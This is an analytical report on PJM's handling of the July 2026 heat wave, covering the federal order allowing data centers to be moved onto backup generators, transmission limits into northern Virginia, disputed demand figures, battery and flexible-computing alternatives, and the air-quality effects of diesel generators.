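PJM did not order any data center onto its generators during the heat wave. It warned on July 2 and again on July 3 that it might, but withdrew each warning within three hours. At least one data center in Virginia ran diesel generators on July 3, but its owner said it was taking part in a PJM program to cut demand, which is separate from Wright's order.

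### The two evenings

The table combines PJM's published log of emergency steps for July (PJM, 2026) with the demand-response times from *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3*, which Baker (2026) presented to a PJM committee.

| Step | July 2 | July 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First call for demand response | 11:30 a.m. | 11:00 a.m. |
| EEA 2 and emergency demand response | 5:00 p.m. | 2:00 p.m. |
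| Maximum generation | 5:18 p.m., Mid-Atlantic and Dominion | 5:03 p.m., BGE, Pepco and Dominion |
| Backup-generator warning | 5:32 p.m., Mid-Atlantic and Dominion | 5:22 p.m., Dominion only |
| "Deploy all resources" | 5:36 p.m., BGE, Pepco and Dominion | None |
| End of backup-generator warning | 8:20 p.m. | 7:50 p.m. |
| End of EEA 2 | 9:00 p.m. | 8:45 p.m. |

On July 2, PJM took four emergency steps in 36 minutes. In the last, "deploy all resources," it told power plants around Baltimore, Washington and much of Virginia to raise every running unit to its emergency maximum and start every idle one. Demand across the region peaked 19 minutes later, at 5:55 p.m. PJM never took the next step for data centers, the backup-generator action, which gives them 15 minutes to switch. It also did not declare EEA 3, lower the voltage on local lines or cut off anyone's power.

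The 5 p.m. call for emergency demand response came too late for customers entitled to two hours' notice, who didn't have to cut their use until 7 p.m., more than an hour after the peak. On July 3 PJM made the same call at 2 p.m., so even the slowest customers had to respond by 4 p.m. PJM had probably learned from the evening before, because demand was lower on July 3 and there was no other obvious reason to call earlier.

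### How tight was the supply?

PJM's two figures for the July 2 peak led to conflicting reports about whether it was a record. *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) gives the metered peak, the most that customers drew at any moment, as 162,713 MW. The "unrestricted" peak, an estimate of what customers would have used between 5 and 6 p.m. if PJM had not called on demand response, was 168,158 MW.

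The metered figure is below the 2006 record of 165,563 MW, and the unrestricted figure is above it. E&E News' *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* correctly called July 2 the second-highest day ever based on the metered figure, while Micek (2026), writing for S&P Global, correctly reported an all-time record based on the unrestricted one. The unrestricted figure better reflects how much electricity people wanted, but the power plants only had to supply the metered amount.

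The companies that sign customers up for demand response expected cuts averaging about 6,113 MW from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. on July 2 and 5,037 MW over the same hours on July 3. At 3 kW per home, the July 2 figure equals the demand of about 2 million homes. PJM gave the companies until mid-September to submit the meter data that would show how much their customers actually cut. The gap of about 5,400 MW between the two peak figures suggests that customers delivered most of the expected cuts, though one figure covers a moment and the other an hour.

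Power plant failures made the shortage much worse. At the July 2 peak, 18,363 MW of generation was out of service, about 3,500 MW more than at the previous day's peak. The normal level for the season is 12,800 MW, according to *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026), an article for ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in much of PJM's territory. Outages exceeded that level by more than 5,500 MW, nearly as much as all the expected demand response. If outages had been at the normal level, PJM might not have needed to warn data centers.

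The need for power from sources other than wind and solar also peaked later than total demand. When total demand peaked, wind and solar were supplying nearly 14,000 MW, which left 148,990 MW for everything else. That remainder, which grid operators call net load, later rose to 153,498 MW. Total demand had started to fall by then, but solar output was presumably falling faster as the sun went down. This would explain why PJM kept the backup-generator warning in place for more than two hours after total demand peaked.

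PJM also cut its exports to other grids, including about 4,000 megawatt-hours of deliveries it normally treats as guaranteed. According to Hanson, PJM became a net importer for part of July 3 and 4.

### Why the lines into Virginia mattered

PJM needed more power in the BGE, Pepco and Dominion area. In its June 27 request to the Energy Department, PJM had named imports into that area as a possible problem. The area relies on power delivered over long high-voltage lines. As the flow on those lines increases, the voltage at the receiving end becomes harder to maintain, and beyond a certain point it can collapse and black out the area. PJM caps the flow to stay below that point.

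Dajewski reported that on July 2 these caps were limiting how much power could reach the area. A spare power plant in Illinois was then of little use to Virginia, because its output would have had to travel over lines that were already full. During the heat wave, PJM had to cancel about 12,000 megawatt-hours of imports from other grids to relieve overloaded lines, while it was asking customers to use less power.

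The log also has local signs of the same problem. PJM issues a type of warning when the failure of one more line or transformer would overload other equipment nearby. It issued 28 of these on July 2, including 14 for Dominion's zone. Six of the Dominion warnings came between 5:00 and 5:27 p.m., just before the backup-generator warning. In all six, PJM noted that it had no power plant or switching available to fix the overload, so it would have had to cut off customers in the area if the failure had happened. Several of the day's warnings concerned equipment at the Loudoun and Pleasant View substations in Loudoun County, which includes Ashburn's huge cluster of data centers.

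This is why backup generators in northern Virginia were so useful to PJM that evening. When a data center in Ashburn switches to its generators, it frees up power on the Virginia side of the bottleneck, where PJM could not easily send more. Switching a data center in Ohio would have added to the power already stuck on the other side. By July 3 PJM had narrowed its warning to Dominion alone.

PJM logged both warnings under "transmission security." The order mentions only EEA 3, so it was unclear whether PJM could use the generators for a transmission problem alone. On both evenings the whole region was already at EEA 2, so PJM could have argued that EEA 3 was close. PJM's case would have been weaker if only Virginia had been short of power.

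The bottleneck remained after the heat wave. When PJM asked for another order on September 1, it cited limits on north-to-south power flows and said it might call on demand response in the same three zones.

### How close did PJM come?

In the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), Wright wrote that conditions on the evening of July 2 "nearly compelled" PJM to use the generators. He was paraphrasing PJM's request for the extension, in which PJM had written more carefully that it was close to taking the step "if certain system contingencies were to have arisen."

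A contingency is the sudden loss of a plant or line, so PJM meant that it would probably have needed the generators if something else had failed. No big enough failure followed. Beasley quoted a similar condition from PJM's July 3 public statement that it had enough supply if plants and lines "perform as expected." PJM's version is more useful because it shows that PJM had used up most of its protection against the next failure but was still meeting demand.

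There is strong evidence that PJM did not use the order. Its log through July 28 lists two backup-generator warnings but no backup-generator action. Hanson wrote that the step "was not exercised," and PJM said the same, according to Spotlight PA. The Department of Energy's page for the order lists no report from PJM that it had used the generators, but this is weak evidence because nobody had to publish such a report.

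Both warnings also fell under the original June 30 order. The extension took effect just before midnight on July 3, four hours after the second warning ended. Thunderstorms then brought cooler weather, and demand dropped over the holiday weekend. PJM told demand-response customers around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia that it might need them on July 4. But it did not tell data centers to get their backup generators ready at any point during the four days of the extended order, which BGR described as giving data centers priority.

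### Why some data centers ran diesel anyway

On July 3, dark smoke rose above ACC9, a Digital Realty data center in Ashburn. Business Insider's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026) describes a video and photos of it. Digital Realty said it had turned on its generators as part of a PJM program to reduce demand on the grid at peak times.

That explanation fits PJM's rules and the timing. Baker explained to PJM's members that demand response comes in two kinds. "Emergency" demand response is for customers whose generators have environmental permits that let them run only after PJM declares EEA 2. All other customers are "pre-emergency," and PJM can call on them sooner. When PJM declared EEA 2 at 2 p.m. on July 3, it also called on the emergency group, and the first of those customers had to respond by 2:30. A data center in that group could therefore legally run diesel generators,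 and get paid for it, without an order from Wright.

It is hard to say how many data centers switched to their generators. Data centers make up around 5% of the participants in PJM's demand-response programs, according to Business Insider. If they also supplied 5% of the cuts, that would be about 300 MW on July 2, the equivalent of a few large facilities. But a data center uses much more power than a typical customer, so their share of the cuts could be larger. Some may also reduce their use without burning diesel, for example by delaying computing work.

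Other generators may have been running for reasons unrelated to PJM. Operators test their generators regularly, and a data center switches to them automatically if its own supply fails. A neighbor who sees or smells the exhaust can't tell why a generator is running.

Two incidents later in July show how easily people could connect a running generator with the wrong cause:

- Generators at a Vantage data center in Sterling, near Ashburn, ran for nearly 24 hours on July 16 and 17, and one resident left his home because of the noise and fumes. Northern Virginia Magazine attributed this to a power failure. PJM had an emergency order in force that week, but it issued no backup-generator warning and never reached EEA 2.
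- Later that month a high-voltage line failed, and about 3,800 MW of data centers in northern Virginia switched themselves to backup power without warning, as PJM explained afterward. That was many times the size of a typical power plant failure, and PJM had not asked for it.

Virginia had no public count of generator use, at least at the start of the year. Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators* covered the first such order for PJM, which a winter storm prompted in January. After the storm, a spokesperson for the state's environmental regulator told Inside Climate News that the agency did not know how many diesel generators had run. John McAuliff, a state delegate from Loudoun County who had proposed a bill requiring data centers to notify the regulator, said, "Right now, there's no one telling you." Some data centers could have switched voluntarily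 on July 2 or 3 without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Where the figure of 1,799 hours came from

The most specific claim that data centers ran diesel generators on a large scale comes from the British magazine The Ecologist. In *Heatwaves intensify data centre crisis*, Alexander (2026) wrote that PJM had asked data centers and other large customers to switch to their own power during July's two heat waves, and that it had "relied on generators running for 1,799 hours" beyond their permit limits, which provided 9 GW of relief. The surrounding paragraphs are about smoke from data centers' diesel generators, so most readers would assume she meant those generators.

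They were power plants. Alexander linked to two sets of PJM slides, and the figures in them add up to her totals. Dajewski presented the first set in July. The second, *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026), is from August.

| | June 29 to July 5 | July 14 to 17 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours above permit limits | 1,107 | 692 | 1,799 |
| Capacity of the generators involved | 3.25 GW | 5.47 GW | 8.72 GW |
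| Number of power plants | 17 | 20 | |

The hours in the first column fall under the emissions waiver order. PJM (2026) requested that order so that "all electric generating units" in its region could run at full output despite their permits. Hanson also counted the 3.25 GW under the waiver and discussed the authority over data centers separately.

The second column is easier to misread because on July 14 the Department of Energy combined the power plant waiver and the authority over backup generators, including those at data centers, in a single order. Dajewski's figures cover the generators with permit problems that PJM had listed for the waiver. PJM did not direct any backup generators to run that week, so none of the 692 hours could have come from the backup generator authority.

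The 9 GW sum is also a misleading measure of what the power plants did. It adds the full capacity of plants that ran in two different weeks, and it double-counts any plant that exceeded its limits in both weeks. PJM never had an extra 9 GW at one time. The 1,799 hours are also a total across many generating units. In the first heat wave, 94 units accounted for 1,107 hours, an average of about 12 each.

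Alexander was right that PJM relied on generation that exceeded its environmental limits, and her report of black smoke near data centers is consistent with what happened in Ashburn. But the slides do not support the claim she made by combining the two.

She also quoted an alert that a local group, the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, sent to its supporters on July 1. It began, "Diesel generators turning on!" The group was reacting to what the order allowed. PJM had gone no further than EEA 1 that day, had not yet called on demand response, and did not issue its first backup-generator warning until the following evening.

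### Did utilities ask households to save electricity?

Under PJM's manual, a public appeal to save electricity would normally come at around the time PJM declares EEA 2. The July log has no entry for an appeal to the whole region. PJM came closest at 5:36 p.m. on July 2, when it sent "deploy all resources" with instructions for utilities in the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones to notify their managers that they "should consider the use of public appeals." It is not clear whether any of those utilities then made an appeal. An appeal at that hour would have reached people less than 20 minutes before the peak, though it could still have helped later in the evening.

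E&E News reported that grid operators outside PJM, in New York and New England, did send alerts asking consumers to conserve. In northern Virginia, the local political newsletter bridge2blue, in *Record Heat and Data Centers Are Making It Hotter, Drier, and Costlier*, mentioned heat advisories that urged residents, businesses and government offices to save energy. The newsletter is a weak source on this point, and even if it is accurate, the advisories may not have come from a utility. The Henrico County email that Common Dreams cited was about the county's own bills.

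Families were being told to cut back, as critics said, but the clearest examples come from grids outside PJM. Within PJM, the large cuts on July 2 and 3 came from customers who had agreed to them in advance in exchange for payment.

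## Do data centers that power themselves help the grid or burden it?

A data center that switches to its own generators helps a grid that is short of power, as long as it leaves and returns when the grid operator expects it to. Because this frees only the electricity the data center was using, households are better off than if it had stayed on the grid that evening, but no better off than if nobody had built it. Officials and the industry mostly had the first comparison in mind and the order's critics had the second, so both could be right.

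### What a switched megawatt is worth

A data center that stops drawing 100 MW helps the grid slightly more than a power plant that starts producing 100 MW, because power lines lose some electricity as heat. With losses of 5%, a distant plant has to produce about 105 MW to have the same effect.

Location matters far more than losses. When a data center on the Virginia side of the July 2 bottleneck powers itself, it relieves the crowded lines as well as the power plants, and it makes local voltage easier to maintain. Most of PJM's data center load is on that side. Of the large loads that utilities reported for the July 2025 peak, nearly all of them data centers, 68% of the total was in Dominion's zone, according to PJM's load forecast accuracy report (2026).

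Backup generators also start quickly. A standby diesel generator normally starts in under a minute, because the batteries that keep the servers running until then last only a few minutes. A large coal plant can need many hours to start from cold.

Grid operators have used backup generators under emergency orders at least once, in Florida in February 2026, when the Energy Department issued three orders during exceptionally cold weather, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). PJM had the same authority in January, May and July but never used it, so nobody has yet seen how well its procedure works.

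### The estimate of 35 GW

Wright was already using the 35 GW figure months before the heat wave. At a gas industry forum on December 2, 2025, he complained that the country had 35 GW of backup generators "sitting there today, and you can't turn them on." He argued that running them for a few hours a year would add 35 GW to the grid's capacity. *Wright floats backup generators as grid fix* (Dabbs, 2025) reports that the department did not reply to a request for the data behind the estimate.

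The department never seems to have explained its method. It repeated the figure as "more than 35" GW on June 30 and again on July 26, in its announcement for the Southwest Power Pool, *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Across 17 States Amid Period of Hot Weather* (Department of Energy, 2026). The estimate hardly changed over those eight months, although data centers were installing generators throughout, so it was probably a single count that nobody updated.

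35 GW may be too low an estimate of installed generator capacity. BDCP, a group that wants communities to decide whether and how companies build data centers, estimates in *Diesel Generators at Data Centers* that US data centers alone had 55 GW of diesel generators in 2024. The report counts more than 10,500 generators with permits in Virginia by the end of 2025, with a combined capacity of 27 GW.

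However, 35 GW looks too high as a measure of relief for the grid. Many backup generators can't send power to the grid, so starting one helps only by replacing electricity the site was drawing. BDCP puts US data centers' 2024 consumption at about 200 terawatt-hours, an average of roughly 23 GW. If every data center had left the grid at once that year, demand would have fallen by about that much, however many generators they owned.

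The gap is widest in Virginia, where the 27 GW of permitted generators is almost five times the 5.6 GW of large load that utilities reported in Dominion's zone for July 2025. Data centers keep spare units in case some fail, and they size their generators for a full building even though it may be half empty. Some permits are presumably for generators that aren't installed yet.

Consumption has grown since 2024, and factories and other large sites could add to the total. But the order exempts hospitals, which Dabbs lists among the sites that typically have such generators. Wright's claim about expanding the grid by 35 GW would hold only if the customers that PJM and other operators may call on were drawing 35 GW at the time.

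### How much could PJM call on?

The useful limit for PJM is therefore the amount of electricity its data centers draw. For the July 2025 peak, utilities in four zones reported about 8,170 MW:

| Zone | Reported large load, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Dominion | 5,563 MW |
| American Electric Power (Ohio and nearby states) | 1,726 MW |
| Commonwealth Edison (northern Illinois) | 623 MW |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 255 MW |

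The true total was higher because several other zones had no historical data and PJM withheld the figure for Baltimore, which would have revealed a single customer's use.

PJM's average load was about 2,060 MW higher in the first seven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to Utility Dive (2026). PJM's independent market monitor had already attributed the region's recent growth almost entirely to data centers, the American Public Power Association reported. Peak load was also 1,400 MW higher on July 1, 2026, than on June 23, 2025, according to figures that Dajewski presented. Both days had the same average temperature across the region, 95 degrees, and the same score on an index of heat and humidity.

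If data centers account for all of that growth, they were drawing about 10,000 MW in July 2026, or about 6% of the July 2 peak. Including the missing zones could raise this rough estimate by 1,000 MW or more.

PJM could not have moved all 10,000 MW. Some sites are below the 50 MW threshold in its request, some serve critical needs, and some were already cutting their use under demand-response contracts. Others would need more than 15 minutes to switch. Hatch asked utilities about switching times in April, but PJM does not appear to have published the answers. How much load can move also remains partly unsettled until an emergency begins. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM and the utilities work out the amount for each zone when PJM issues the warning that comes before the switch.

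A better idea of the amount comes from later in July, when about 3,800 MW of data centers in northern Virginia accidentally switched off the grid. At least that much load can evidently leave well within 15 minutes, though automatic equipment triggered the switch, not a person responding to a phone call. The amount actually available to PJM is probably between 4,000 MW and 10,000 MW. That would be a lot on an evening like July 2, when demand response was supposed to deliver about 6,100 MW.

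PJM may soon have a firmer number. The plan it sent to federal regulators in August includes a registry of large loads, Power Magazine reported.

### What the companies and PJM said

Aaron Tinjum of the Data Center Coalition told Wittenberg and Storrow that data centers would use backup power "where appropriate" and "work closely with utilities and grid operators." That promise is a little weaker than the order, which requires compliance. But at least one of the region's big data center companies, Digital Realty, did cooperate in practice, running generators under a PJM program on July 3.

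In its January notice to large users, PJM said it expected to get through the winter storm without the new procedure but wanted "every tool at our disposal." It has explained the shortage in two ways. Spokesman Daniel Lockwood attributed the high forecast for July 2 to hot temperatures, Wittenberg and Storrow reported. Two months earlier, in PJM's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026), an executive had described load growth "driven by data centers that is outpacing the addition of new generation." The two explanations are compatible, since a hot day adds to demand that data centers are already raising.

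Dominion and Exelon would have had the hardest job if PJM had ordered the switch. Exelon owns BGE and Pepco, so the two companies run the local networks in all three zones where PJM was shortest of power. Dajewski credited the transmission owners as a group with postponing less important maintenance during the heat wave, and crews made several emergency repairs around midnight to keep lines available for the next day's peak. That work matters to the case for switching because every line out of service further limits how much power can flow into Virginia.

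Duke, whose assurance BGR cited, has one PJM zone, in Ohio and Kentucky, which joined in 2012. Duke expected to meet demand and was right about that zone, since PJM did not order any utility to cut off customers. But its assurance is weak evidence of how tight supply was across the region. The July 2 alert covered all of PJM, including Duke's zone, and the bottleneck separated spare power in Ohio from the areas that needed it.

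### When data centers leave without warning

Switching to generators can also destabilize the grid. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, and each attempt caused another brief drop in voltage, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Many data centers had set their systems to switch to backup power after a few such disturbances in quick succession, and about 1,500 MW of load left the grid almost at once.

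No operator had asked the data centers to disconnect, and the region wasn't short of power. Power plants were still producing electricity for them, so frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to switch off equipment that normally supports the voltage. Many of the data centers then had to reconnect by hand. In a January 2025 review of the event, NERC warned that larger losses of demand could be harder to control.

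The 3,800 MW that disconnected in July 2026 was two and a half times as much. A grid operator who is short of power would welcome a drop in demand of that size if it came gradually and with notice, but a sudden, unannounced drop leaves the operator with a surplus equal to the output of several power plants and no idea how long it will last. Each data center disconnects at the first sign of trouble to protect its own servers, and hundreds of them with similar settings will tend to disconnect together.

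The fix is mostly in settings and design. Power plants have to stay connected through brief voltage drops, a requirement called ride-through, and NERC has been working toward something similar for large loads. In September 2025 it issued an alert recommending that utilities study how large loads behave in a disturbance and set technical requirements for connecting them. Utilities had to report how they responded, but the recommendations were not binding. A binding standard for large loads is hard to write without first defining them, and PJM's *Manual 13 Revision 98 Executive Summary* (2026) noted in June that NERC still had no approved definition.

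Wright's backup-generation order gave PJM authority to move data centers off the grid, but it doesn't address data centers that disconnect suddenly on their own, as happened on July 10, 2024. Requiring data centers to stay connected through short disturbances would reduce that risk without weakening PJM's ability to call on their generators later.

### Running for hours and coming back

Peter Adams of Carnegie Mellon University compared backup diesel generators with the existing grid and warned that spreading generation over many small units creates more potential points of failure and makes problems harder to locate. A large site may have close to 200 generators, according to Energy Connects' *US Eyes Diesel Generators to Meet Growing AI Power Demand*. If each has a 1% chance of failing to start, an invented but plausible figure, the operator should expect about two failures on average each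 time they are all started.

Spare generators normally cover a couple of failures, but a shared fault, such as a bad batch of fuel or a control system failure, could stop the whole row. The data center's operator would then want to go back to the grid, and PJM would regain the load when it had the least power to spare. PJM therefore needs to hold some reserve in case a data center running on generators returns.

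Fuel was unlikely to be a problem on July 2, when the backup-generator warning lasted less than three hours. Data centers commonly store enough diesel for a day or more, and the Vantage generators in Sterling ran for nearly 24 hours later that month. Fuel could run short over a week of hot evenings, when hundreds of sites would be ordering from the same suppliers. Most of the engines are standby models, which manufacturers design to run for a limited number of hours a year. A few summer evenings fall well within those limits, but using the generators as routine supply would wear them out faster and make them less dependable as backup for the sites.

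Data centers need to return to grid power as carefully as they leave it. In its January notice, PJM asked even those that were running generators on their own initiative to arrange their return with the transmission owner. A company that runs its generators to help the grid can still cause problems if it switches back at the wrong time.

These risks are manageable if PJM calls on the generators rarely and for a few hours. They grow with the number of sites, the length of each run and how often PJM uses the generators, which is a good reason to keep them as a last resort.

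### Are data centers the arsonists?

In its July 1 alert, the Coalition to Protect Prince William County rejected the idea that diesel generators save lives when data centers are taking so much of the power. In the version Alexander quoted, the coalition wrote that being grateful to data centers for leaving the grid is like "thanking the arsonist for bringing you a bucket of water." The complaint about saving lives was probably aimed at Wright, whose orders used that phrase.

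The table helps show whether data centers caused the July 2 shortage by comparing their contribution with those of the heat and power plant failures.

| Contribution on July 2 | Approximate size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra demand from the heat | 24,000 MW | Rise in the daily peak from June 29 to July 2 |
| Data centers | 10,000 MW | Utility reports for 2025 plus a year's growth |
| Unusual power plant outages | 5,500 MW | Outages at the peak minus the seasonal norm |

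The peak rose from 144,200 MW on Monday, June 29, to 168,300 MW on Thursday, July 2, in Dajewski's figures, which add back the effect of demand response. A rise of about 24,000 MW in three days was too fast to come from new data centers, so nearly all of it came from the weather, and most of it from air conditioning. Hanson likewise attributed summer peaks largely to air conditioners. Air conditioning used more power in total than it added over those three days, because June 29 was already warm, with an average high of 88 degrees.

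Air conditioning was therefore by far the largest part of the peak. According to PJM's January load forecast (2026), households account for about 37% of the region's electricity use, roughly six times the share of data centers. But grid operators have planned for air conditioning for decades, and the change in demand has come from data centers.

Without data centers, demand on July 2 would have fallen well short of the old record of 165,563 MW, set in August 2006 when far fewer data centers were on the grid. Subtracting 10,000 MW for data centers from the July 2 figure leaves about 158,000 MW for all other customers. Their demand was lower than in 2006, even though July 2 had the highest combined heat and humidity PJM has ever recorded. The drop is probably due to more efficient appliances, rooftop solar panels and the loss of some heavy industry.

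With 10,000 MW less data center demand, the day probably wouldn't have been an emergency. That reduction is larger than all the demand response PJM called on that day. A normal level of plant outages might also have prevented the emergency. No single contributor was enough to produce the near miss. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of lower demand, because plant owners would have kept fewer plants open if they had not expected data centers to buy the power.

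The charge is strongest where the group made it. More than two-thirds of the reported load was in Dominion's zone, which includes Prince William County and lies behind the bottleneck. A resident there could reasonably conclude that data centers were the main reason the local grid was tight, even though they made up only 6% of demand across PJM.

The group's bucket comparison understates how much data centers can help. A data center that switches completely to its own generators removes all of its demand from the grid for as long as they run, and if every data center did this, none of the grid's load would come from data centers. But the relief lasts only a few hours, the exhaust stays in the neighborhood, and the same demand is back on the grid the next morning. The group is right that data centers deserve no special gratitude for this, but that doesn't show that residents would have been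 better off if the data centers had stayed connected.

Unlike an arsonist, who acts alone and in secret, data center companies applied for their connections and got them. In November 2025, PJM's market monitor filed a complaint against it with federal regulators. PA Environment Daily's *PJM Market Monitor Files Complaint With FERC* (2025) quotes the monitor's charge that PJM was proposing to connect large data centers "that it cannot serve reliably." The monitor wanted PJM to add such customers only when the region had enough lines and power plants to serve them. If that complaint is sound, some of the blame belongs to the people who approved the connections.

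The group's argument will probably get stronger. PJM expects its summer peak to rise from about 156,000 MW in 2026 to 222,000 MW in 2036. Abe Silverman, a former New Jersey utility regulator, told Wittenberg and Storrow that projected data center demand would "dwarf" what is there now.

### Did the previous administration cause the shortage?

In the July 26 announcement, Wright blamed the shortage on the Biden administration's "energy subtraction policies," which he said had weakened the grid. He had made much the same accusation on June 30.

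This argument has some merit, because PJM has been losing power plants that can run at any hour. In keynote slides, PJM's Jason Connell (2025) forecast that 40 GW would retire between 2022 and 2030, or 21% of the region's installed capacity. Coal plants made up 60% of that total and gas plants 30%. The causes in his forecast included policy and poor economics. Micek reported that PJM used every available generator on July 2, so a few more gigawatts of working coal plants would have helped.

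The timing also partly fits Wright's account. In a July fact sheet, the Department of Energy (2025) estimated that companies can build a data center in 18 months but need more than three times as long to add the generation to serve it. By that estimate, a plant ready for July 2026 had to be started before 2022, in Biden's first year or earlier.

But the same fact sheet undercuts the accusation. It says the country will need 100 GW of new peak supply by 2030, half of it because of data centers. In the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), Wright himself had quoted NERC's finding that data centers were the main source of PJM's growing demand. When PJM's capacity auction for 2027 and 2028 fell 6,517 MW short of the amount needed for reliability, PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* blamed a surge in data center load and "the realities of global supply chain friction,"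 neither of which is a Biden administration policy.

Texas is a useful comparison because it had the same presidents as the PJM states. Its grid is also central to the data center boom, and demand there set a state record in mid-July. Yet *Extreme heat offers sneak peak of grid's data center challenges* (Storrow, 2026) reported that the Texas operator took no emergency measures and that prices did not jump. Storrow attributed the difference to the state's large supply of solar power and batteries, which PJM lacks. Texas also has different market rules and connects new plants at a different speed, so solar and batteries may not be the whole explanation. But if federal policy before 2025 had been the main cause of shortages, Texas should have struggled too.

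The Texas case also weakens the arsonist charge a little, because it shows that fast growth in data centers does not have to end in an emergency if supply grows with it. In PJM, net load rose by 4,500 MW after total demand peaked on July 2, and batteries charged at midday could have covered much of that increase.

### Cleaner ways to leave the grid

The order's definition of backup generation includes batteries, so a data center could comply without burning any fuel. A four-hour battery would have outlasted the backup-generator warning on both evenings. It could also switch over almost instantly and recharge overnight, when demand is lower.

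Cost is less of an obstacle to replacing diesel generators with batteries than it used to be. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* cites June 2025 estimates from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a federal research center, of about $1,000 per kilowatt for a diesel generator and $1,300 for a four-hour battery. For a 100 MW site, that is about $100 million for diesel and $130 million for batteries, but diesel costs more in the long run because of fuel and maintenance.

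That comparison understates the extra cost of batteries. Data centers buy generators to keep running through outages that may last days, which a four-hour battery can't do. Most would therefore buy the battery in addition to the generators, so the extra cost for the 100 MW site would be the full $130 million. The site would need to recover some of that through demand-response payments or by connecting to the grid sooner.

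Shifting computing work needs much less equipment. Training an AI model can often pause or slow down for a few hours, while a search engine or a hospital's records system has to respond at once. In May 2025, the startup Emerald AI tested this on 256 AI chips at a commercial data center in Phoenix. Its software slowed the flexible jobs and left the urgent ones alone. This cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours during peak demand, and the jobs still met the performance limits the testers had set.

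The test used a cluster of 256 chips, which draws a few hundred kilowatts at most, while PJM was short by thousands of megawatts. If all 10,000 MW of data centers in PJM could match the 25% cut, they would free 2,500 MW, a little under half of the capacity lost to unusual plant outages on July 2. Not all of them could, because much of the load is ordinary cloud computing that customers expect to work at any hour. A site that can cut only a quarter of its load this way would still need generators or batteries to leave the grid entirely.

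Some companies have gone beyond tests and signed contracts to reduce their power use. In August 2025, Google announced an agreement with Indiana Michigan Power, a utility inside PJM, to cut back its machine-learning work when the utility's system is under strain. Such agreements have a practical advantage over the emergency order because the utility knows in advance how much demand will fall and how quickly.

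PJM's August proposal could make these options more attractive because some large loads would face cuts earlier in a shortage, and therefore more often, than under the emergency order. A company that expects to leave the grid on several evenings each summer has more reason to pay for a battery or flexible software than one that expects to do so once in several years.

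## What would running the generators do to nearby residents?

Running diesel generators for a few hours on a hot evening would worsen the air for people who live beside data centers, especially those with asthma, but would probably cause very few deaths. Frequent or much longer runs would be more serious. This judgment rests on computer models and permit records. PJM never told data centers to switch to generators in early July, and nobody seems to have measured illness near the generators while many were running.

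### What the engines give off

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), carbon monoxide, fine particles, fuel vapors, and toxic compounds such as formaldehyde and benzene, according to the law firm Williams Mullen's *Frequently Asked Air Questions (FAAQs)* (2026). NOx irritates the airways and helps form ozone, the main ingredient of summer smog. The fine particles do the most damage because they lodge deep in the lungs. They contribute to asthma and early death, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recognizes no safe level of exposure to them.

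Wittenberg and Storrow reported that the EPA also treats the emissions as a possible human carcinogen. Cancer risk builds up over years of exposure, so a single evening would add very little.

Diesel generators emit 200 to 600 times as much NOx as gas-fired power plants for the same amount of electricity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes*. That range fits a comparison with modern gas plants that have good pollution controls. The gap would be much smaller compared with the old gas plants that grid operators start up only on the hottest days.

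Most of the difference comes from equipment in the exhaust. A well-controlled plant uses selective catalytic reduction, which sprays a chemical into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst to turn NOx into nitrogen and water. Han, Wu and colleagues explain in *Health-Informed Computing* (2024) that most backup generators in northern Virginia lack this equipment and meet only the EPA's older Tier 2 standard. Cleaner Tier 4 generators cost more and are more complicated to run.

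Regulators accepted Tier 2 engines because they expected them to run only in emergencies. A site with dozens of generators could count as a major source of pollution, which would bring much stricter requirements. Most large data centers avoid this by accepting an annual cap on running hours or fuel under a "synthetic minor" permit. That is reasonable for engines that rarely run, but it means the engines lack pollution controls when a grid operator asks for all of them to run at once.

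Owners could reduce the soot without replacing the engines by burning treated vegetable oil. According to Williams Mullen, Rolls-Royce found that this fuel cut particle emissions from its own generators by 50% to 80%, but NOx by only 8%.

### Why hot, still days make it worse

Heat waves in the eastern United States often come with light winds, so exhaust lingers near the ground. The air also mixes less toward sunset, as the ground begins to cool. PJM is most likely to need the generators around then, as it nearly did on July 2.

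Sunlight turns NOx and fuel vapors into ozone, and heat speeds up the reactions. Fresh exhaust uses up some ozone close to the engines, so the nearest neighbors would breathe mostly nitrogen dioxide and soot, while people miles downwind would get more of the ozone. Some permits restrict generators during the summer ozone season for this reason.

*Heat adds to strains on areas with data centers* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Shaolei Ren, a professor at the University of California, Riverside, who worked on the study by Han and colleagues, as saying that running too many diesel generators in a heat wave could be "a disaster for the local air quality." People who can stay inside with the windows shut and the air conditioning on would breathe less of the exhaust.

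### How long may the generators normally run?

Federal rules put no limit on an emergency generator's hours during a real emergency, such as a power failure. They allow 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance. An owner may use up to 50 of those hours to help the local grid outside emergencies, but may never run the generator just to save or earn money when power is expensive. An owner who exceeds the limits may have to add pollution controls or replace the engine.

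Virginia's rules are stricter. They define an emergency as a sudden and reasonably unforeseeable event that cuts off a site's main power supply for reasons beyond the owner's control. Inside Climate News reported that Tier 2 generators may run only in emergencies, for up to 500 hours, while Tier 4 generators may also run at other times. The 500-hour limit probably comes from the EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, which recommends that figure as a default for estimating how long an emergency generator might run in a bad year.

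Several of these rules changed in 2025 and 2026:

| Date | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | EPA | Explained how data centers can use the 50 hours to help the grid |
| January 2026 | Virginia | Began treating some planned power outages as emergencies |
| January 2026 | Illinois | Began requiring Tier 4 standards for many new data center generators |
| July 2026 | Virginia | Began expecting Tier 4-style controls in new applications from data centers |
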